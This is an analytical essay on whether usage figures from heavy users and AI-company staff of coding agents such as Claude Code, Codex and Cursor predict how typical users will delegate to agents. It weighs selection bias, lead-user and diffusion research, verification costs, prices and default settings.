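Anthropic's February and June usage studies and its comparison of harm in auto and manual sessions all used data from before August 14. Extending the February study's auto-approval curve with data from this autumn would combine data from people who changed a setting with data mostly from people who didn't.

### What publishers would need to report

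Outsiders could apply these methods without seeing any transcripts. They would need counts and averages that a company can calculate from its own records.

| What to report | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| How many users and sessions could have used the mode, and how many did | Calculate the opt-in rate and bounds |
| Averages counted by user and by session, with medians | Separate the typical user from the typical session |
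| Averages for opted-in users by tenure, weekly use and kind of task, with the number of all users in each group | Reweight the sample |
| The share of runs that the analysis left out, with reasons | Extend the bounds to all use |
| Mode use and average autonomy for each plan, week by week around a default change, for people who were already customers | Calculate the Wald estimate |
| Whether the user, an employer or the default chose the mode | Distinguish people who opted in from default followers |
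| Dates of changes to prices, models and the mode's own rules | Judge whether something else caused a change |

The week-by-week figures should include everyone on the plan, whichever mode they used, because the numerator of the Wald formula is the change across all users, not just those in auto mode. Publishers should also give margins of error that account for many sessions coming from the same person or company.

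On October 15, Anthropic added the permission mode and the classifier's verdict to the records of permission decisions that Claude Code can export to a customer's monitoring system. On November 3, it added the customer's plan to exported records. A large employer can now see which mode each decision happened in without inferring it from other entries. The employer would still have to infer the mode for earlier sessions, including those from before auto mode became the default on its plan.

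## Whether today's heaviest users show future use

Opt-in figures can overstate typical use today and still be a good guide to typical use in a year or two. If most people are moving toward the way the heaviest users already work, those users' unusual habits make the figures more useful for forecasting.

The companies with the most data have all suggested that today's heaviest use of agents may show how others will use them later. In its February study, Anthropic wrote that the longest Claude Code turns "point to where autonomy is heading". Hollick thinks Cursor's most engaged users may offer an early view of how others will work. Johnston and colleagues accept that OpenAI's staff don't represent the typical organization, but think they show what agent use may look like when few obstacles remain. *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of that study, is less guarded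 and describes longer, more complex and more varied use of agents as "likely to be what the future of work looks like".

The argument needs four premises:

1. Heavy users are further along a path that other users are also on, and are not a different kind of user.
2. The obstacles that hold other people back, such as cost, security rules and lack of training, will fall.
3. The tasks that later users bring will be as easy to check as today's.
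4. Changes in prices, default settings and products will not send later users down a different path.

Each premise could be false even if the others were true. A law firm could have free access, good training and keen staff, and still be unable to check an agent's work quickly enough to let it run unsupervised.

### What the Codex study found

Johnston and colleagues compared people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's workers in June 2026. The first two rows of the table cover everyone who was active on Codex or ChatGPT, and the last two cover only Codex users. A skill is a saved set of instructions for repeating a piece of work.

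| Measure | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Used at least one skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Codex's share of all tokens is much higher than its share of the average user's tokens because the few people who adopt Codex use it heavily. At outside companies, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all the engineers' tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reports that most people who use AI are still chatting with it.

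The median OpenAI employee has 2.5 hours of agent runtime a day, compared with about 71 hours at the 99th percentile, or "more than 60" according to OpenAI. If OpenAI's staff are a preview of future use, a typical worker would have about 2.5 hours a day, and only about one in a hundred would reach 71. Some of this use is also not very agentic. Only 60.3% of all Codex turns used an external tool, and in the rest Codex mostly just answered.

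The study's best evidence that ordinary users are moving in the same direction is the growing size of their requests. The share of sampled personal users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share who sent at least one that would take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

Both shares would also rise if people sent more requests of the same kind, because each request is another chance to cross the threshold. If all users were alike and every request had the same fixed chance of being large, 2.8 times as many requests per person would explain the one-hour figures, while the eight-hour figures would require about 14 times as many. Growing volume could therefore explain much of the one-hour increase but probably not the eight-hour increase, which suggests that people started handing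 over bigger jobs. The mix of users was also changing quickly, so some of the increase may come from new users with bigger jobs.

### Lead users and early adopters

Since the 1980s, product researchers have studied unusual customers to forecast demand. In *Lead Users* (1986), MIT innovation researcher Eric von Hippel defined lead users as those who have needs that most of the market will have months or years later and who expect to benefit greatly from a solution.

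Glen Urban and von Hippel tested the idea in 1988 on software for designing printed circuit boards. Most of the lead users they found had built their own systems, because commercial ones couldn't handle boards as dense as theirs. Urban and von Hippel turned these users' ideas into a product concept and showed it to a wider group of customers alongside existing alternatives. Nearly four in five ranked it first. The lead users were a good guide because boards were getting denser throughout the industry, so other companies would soon have the same problem.

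Heavy use alone doesn't make someone a lead user. A developer who runs ten agents all night to build games for fun may have a need that few others will share. An accountant who uses an agent twice a week, but has worked out a reliable way to check its reconciliations, may be a better guide to what other accountants will do. Von Hippel's method also identifies a trend from other evidence before looking for people who are ahead on it, whereas the preview argument infers the trend from the heavy users themselves.

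Everett Rogers' *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) sorts people by when they adopt an innovation. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, and the rest an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Rogers described innovators as venturesome, able to cope with uncertainty and able to afford a loss. On that scale, everyone using Codex on a personal plan in June was an innovator, while adoption on business plans had just reached the early majority. But the scale assumes that everyone eventually adopts, so it can't show whether they will.

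Early users have sometimes been a good guide to later use. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross (1943) studied 259 Iowa farmers and found that all but two had switched to hybrid seed corn by 1941. The earliest adopters had tried it on a small part of their land for years, while later ones moved to full use faster because their neighbors had already tested it. The new seed did the same job for nearly everyone, on a crop they already grew.

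The telephone's heaviest early users, by contrast, were a poor guide to its later use. In *America Calling* (1992), Claude Fischer describes how early American telephone companies sold their service mainly to businesses and professionals, and for years regarded social chatting as a misuse of the line. A forecast based on the heaviest callers of the 1880s would have predicted more business calls and missed the social calls that households later made.

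Early use can also understate future use. Johnston and colleagues cite Paul David's 1990 account of factory electrification, in which many owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and left everything else where it was. The larger gains came decades later, when firms gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor. Today's heavy users may likewise be fitting agents into a way of working that will soon be outdated.

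Evidence is mixed on whether lighter users will come to use agents as the heaviest users do now. Within OpenAI, daily runtime grew by a larger percentage among lighter users than among the heaviest, which is consistent with lighter users catching up. But on Claude.ai, long-standing users hand over whole tasks less often than newer users do. Cursor also found that more human involvement was associated with better results from its cloud agents in June 2026. About a third of conversations with a single user message led to a pull request, compared with over four-fifths of those with 12 or more. Projects merged 67% of the pull requests from the short conversations and 59% of those from the long ones, so roughly 22% of short conversations and at least 47% of long ones ended in merged code. People may keep talking because a job is going well, but skilled use doesn't always mean letting the agent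 work without input.

Cursor could use its own records to test whether users follow a common path. It could check whether users in its middle band in January were working by June the way the top band had in January. Comparing two bands in the same month can't show whether users change in this way.

### The longest turns in Claude Code

Anthropic's series on turn length is the main evidence that autonomy is moving in a particular direction. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in the three months to January 2026, while the median and nearly every other percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. Even if the longest turns show how everyone will eventually use agents, hardly anyone else had visibly changed by then. New users could have hidden some change by lowering the average.

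The 99.9th percentile of turn length can double even if no one's long jobs get longer. Suppose ambitious jobs make up 0.5% of turns and all other turns are short. One ambitious job in five lasts more than 22 minutes, and one in twenty lasts more than 45. The 99.9th percentile is then 22 minutes, because a fifth of 0.5% is one turn in a thousand. If ambitious jobs rise to 2% of turns and their durations stay the same, the 99.9th percentile rises to 45 minutes.

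That would still be a real change in how people use the product. But it could come from a small group sending more such jobs, or from new customers who arrive with them, and neither would be much evidence of how the median developer will use the product in the future.

The series also began to fall after mid-January, while the user base was doubling. Anthropic suggests that the new users may have contributed to the decline, and that people returning from the holidays may have replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. If holiday projects helped raise the peak, part of the earlier increase was seasonal. In the invented example, if newcomers doubled the number of turns without adding any ambitious jobs, the share of ambitious jobs would fall from 2% to 1%, and the 99.9th percentile would fall well below 45 minutes. A small decline would therefore suggest that newcomers brought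 some long jobs, or that existing users were still sending more of them.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic also concludes from these figures that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, most users could give agents more autonomy, as the heaviest users do, without waiting for better models.

Part of the case for treating today's heaviest users as a guide to future use is that the longest turns grew smoothly, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that existing models could already do more than people asked of them. The smooth growth is good evidence for the first conclusion. But a gradual change in who sends long jobs would also produce smooth growth, and it would not show that the agent could do the work other people don't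 give it.

Anthropic also cites data from its own staff, which show that Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while they intervened less often. Better models could have caused both changes. If so, staff gave the agent more freedom as it became more capable, and it need not have had any unused capacity.

On METR's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures the time a person would need. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 30 minutes, so a 42-minute turn could already exceed what the benchmark shows it can do reliably.

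Task selection is the larger problem. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, gives an agent 30 and sees it succeed on 27. Applying that 90% success rate to the other 70 would suggest that the agent could have completed 63 more. But if the developer kept those tasks because they suit agents badly, the agent might complete only 40% of them, or 28. The developer would also have to check all 70 to find out which 28 had succeeded. If an unattended agent would fail on most of the extra tasks, the overhang is small.

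Better evidence supports a narrower claim, that many permission prompts are unnecessary. Claude Code users accept 93% to 97% of them, and those rates include people who never chose an autonomous mode. Still, some acceptance is habit, since the paid testers in Anthropic's controlled study approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

A company could measure the overhang by copying a random sample of tasks that people had supervised, running the agent on the copies without supervision in an isolated environment, and having the same people grade the results. The share that met their usual standard would estimate the agent's unused capacity without depending on which tasks people had chosen to hand over.

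### OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters

OpenAI employees who adopted Codex late provide the best evidence that obstacles can disappear quickly. In January 2026, Codex already accounted for more than half of the AI tokens used by the company's engineers, but almost none of those used by its legal and recruiting staff. The share in these departments reached about 20% by early April and roughly 75% within another month.

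These people had not sought out a coding agent in 2025, so enthusiasm for new tools is a weak explanation for what they did in 2026. They also moved to full use faster than the engineers had, much as later farmers in Iowa did compared with the first ones. This is a serious counterexample to the view that agents will always be for programmers.

But few lawyers elsewhere work under those conditions. OpenAI puts no limit on how much its staff use AI, and the increase coincided with a company-wide push that included training sessions and regular feedback. The tools were also improving. Since the whole company got all of this at about the same time, nobody can tell how much each part mattered. The lawyers and recruiters had also chosen to work for an AI company, where using its product presumably helps their standing.

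A high token share also doesn't imply a high degree of autonomy. Suppose a lawyer has 25 short ChatGPT conversations that produce 1,000 tokens each and gives Codex one job that produces 75,000. Codex's share is 75%, even though 25 of the lawyer's 26 requests went to ChatGPT. The study does not report how often lawyers let Codex act without approval.

Some obstacles seem to be easing outside OpenAI. The share of active Codex users who used a skill rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11, and the average outside engineer's share of tokens from Codex roughly quintupled in the first half of the year. Non-developers are the fastest-growing group. OpenAI reports that their number grew 137-fold on personal plans and 189-fold on business plans between August 2025 and early June 2026, though from a very small base.

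The heaviest outside users, however, fell further behind OpenAI's. Daily runtime at the 99th percentile grew by nearly 88% among OpenAI staff after April 7, compared with about 50% on personal plans and 25% on business plans over what appears to be the same period. The ratio of OpenAI's 99th-percentile runtime to that of business plans therefore grew by about half.

Johnston and colleagues note that usage inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked much like usage at outside companies in June 2026. This is consistent with outside companies following OpenAI's pattern several months later, but their usage could still develop differently from here. The average OpenAI engineer was doing most of their AI use in Codex by December 2025 and more than 90% by March 2026. If outside engineers, who were at 26.8% in June, follow the same timetable, they should have passed 50% before the end of 2026,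 which OpenAI has the data to check.

Johnston and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that time alone will close the gap. If a model's capability were all that mattered, people with the same model would use it in similar ways, but they don't. Adoption also depends on things like access to files, managers' expectations and a process for reviewing results. Training can fix some of these, but a hospital's rule against giving software access to patient records exists for other reasons and may well remain after everyone is trained.

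### The developers' own staff

Selection is most extreme in figures on the employees of companies that build agents. These employees are often skilled, have early access and can ask the people who made the tool for help. Anthropic describes its own staff as some of the earliest adopters of AI.

For its 2025 study of those staff, Anthropic compared 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August. According to figures reproduced by OwnYourAI, the longest run of consecutive tool calls per transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The later fall in interventions belongs to a different series, because it starts from 5.4 per session in August, not 4.1. Both series point toward more independence within the company. But the median turn length among all Claude Code users barely changed in the autumn, so any similar shift outside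 the company was either much weaker or hidden by new users.

Cloud agents produced more than 30% of Cursor's own merged pull requests in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026). In September, Cursor launched Projects, a feature in which a coordinating agent directs many others. Lindh says in *Introducing Projects* that new users merge 30% more pull requests and that people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many.

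Those two numbers may describe different people doing different work, so they don't show that today's new user will merge six times as much after some practice. Cursor's engineers use Projects for migrations, in which agents make the same kind of change across a codebase in hundreds of pull requests. An engineer who spreads a migration of 300 pull requests over ten weeks merges 30 a week. A colleague designing a new feature might merge five a week, and would still be doing design work after learning to use Projects. Lindh doesn't give the baseline for either number or the number of people involved.

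Lindh does describe one engineer whose practice changed over time. The engineer, who runs a project to keep Cursor's design consistent, used to review every fix and now steps in only where something needs attention. This is the right kind of evidence for the common-path premise, but it is a single case that the company picked for a product launch.

Staff figures are more useful as a rough upper limit on outside use than as a forecast of it. One in ten Codex users at OpenAI never runs two agents at once, and more than half of the engineers Anthropic surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Most outside workers probably won't do more with the same tools soon. Better products could raise the limit, as they did at both companies.

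### Work that is harder to check

Most of the evidence on heavy use comes from software, where tests make an agent's mistakes easy to catch. On Anthropic's API, no other field accounts for more than a few percent of tool calls. Anthropic says it is an open question whether other fields will follow the same adoption curve, because checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. It expects the shift away from approving each action to be slower, or to take another form, where checking the work requires the same expertise as doing it.

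The time it takes to check results limits how much anyone can delegate. Suppose an agent does jobs that would each take a person an hour. If tests let a developer check each result in 5 minutes, the developer can get through 96 in an eight-hour day. If a lawyer needs 50 minutes to check a contract review, the lawyer can get through only nine. The developer therefore has a good reason to run several agents in parallel, while the lawyer would mostly end up with a longer queue of reviews to check, however capable the agents were.

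Some of the rapid growth among non-developers is still software work, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems that future use will differ from today's. At OpenAI, more than a quarter of what people in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. For example, a recruiter might have Codex write a script to sort applications. That is a familiar task, but the recruiter may be less able than an engineer to tell whether the script is right, so even software could become harder to check as the people using agents change.

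Software may not remain a special case, because agents in other fields could learn to produce work that is easier to verify, for example by quoting the contract passage that supports each claim. Companies could also accept spot checks, as they do with human staff. But a developer's long unattended runs are weak evidence of how agents will be used in a field that doesn't yet have an equivalent of a test suite.

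### Prices, defaults and new products

OpenAI's staff don't pay for their agents' time. At a hypothetical price of $5 an hour, the median employee's 2.5 hours would cost $12.50 a day and the heaviest users' 71 hours would cost $355. Many employers would readily pay $12.50 but want a justification for $355. Jellyfish's *What 800 Companies Tell Us About AI-assisted Engineering* reports that companies across the industry are asking their engineers to justify AI spending, and that Uber's chief technology officer has acknowledged using up the company's AI budget in four months.

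Prices may fall, but cheaper models are weaker. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon had the highest score on Cursor's own coding benchmark, 63.7%, at an average cost of $6.54 per task. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 37.5% at $0.31 per task. An employer that chooses the cheaper model to save money gets an agent that fails more often, so its staff will probably have to supervise the agent more closely than today's heavy users supervise theirs.

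Product changes can lengthen unattended work even when users want the same things as before. Projects, for example, runs on its own remote computer, so a job continues after the user closes their laptop. According to *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026), Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic all extended how long their coding agents could run unattended in the same week of August, and all three added a prompt that controls what the agent may do. Later users may get long runs from their first day, without the months of growing trust that Anthropic sees in its early users.

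Faster text generation shortens turns. Anthropic's Fast Mode generates text 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary version of Opus 4.6. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating text, it would shrink to 18 minutes, even though the agent worked just as independently. A forecast in minutes could therefore be wrong even if people delegate as much as predicted, which is a reason to forecast the size of tasks or the number of human decisions instead.

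Default settings can bring in people who behave quite differently from volunteers. Meredith Fowlie, Catherine Wolfram and colleagues (2021) studied a trial in Sacramento in which an electricity company invited some randomly chosen households to join a plan with higher prices at peak hours and enrolled others automatically. About a fifth of the invited households joined, while more than nine in ten of those enrolled automatically stayed. Households that were on the plan only because of the default also cut their peak use, but by much less than the volunteers did. Anyone generalizing from the volunteers would have correctly predicted that these households would cut their use, but would have greatly overestimated by how much. People who now start in auto mode by default may resemble those households.
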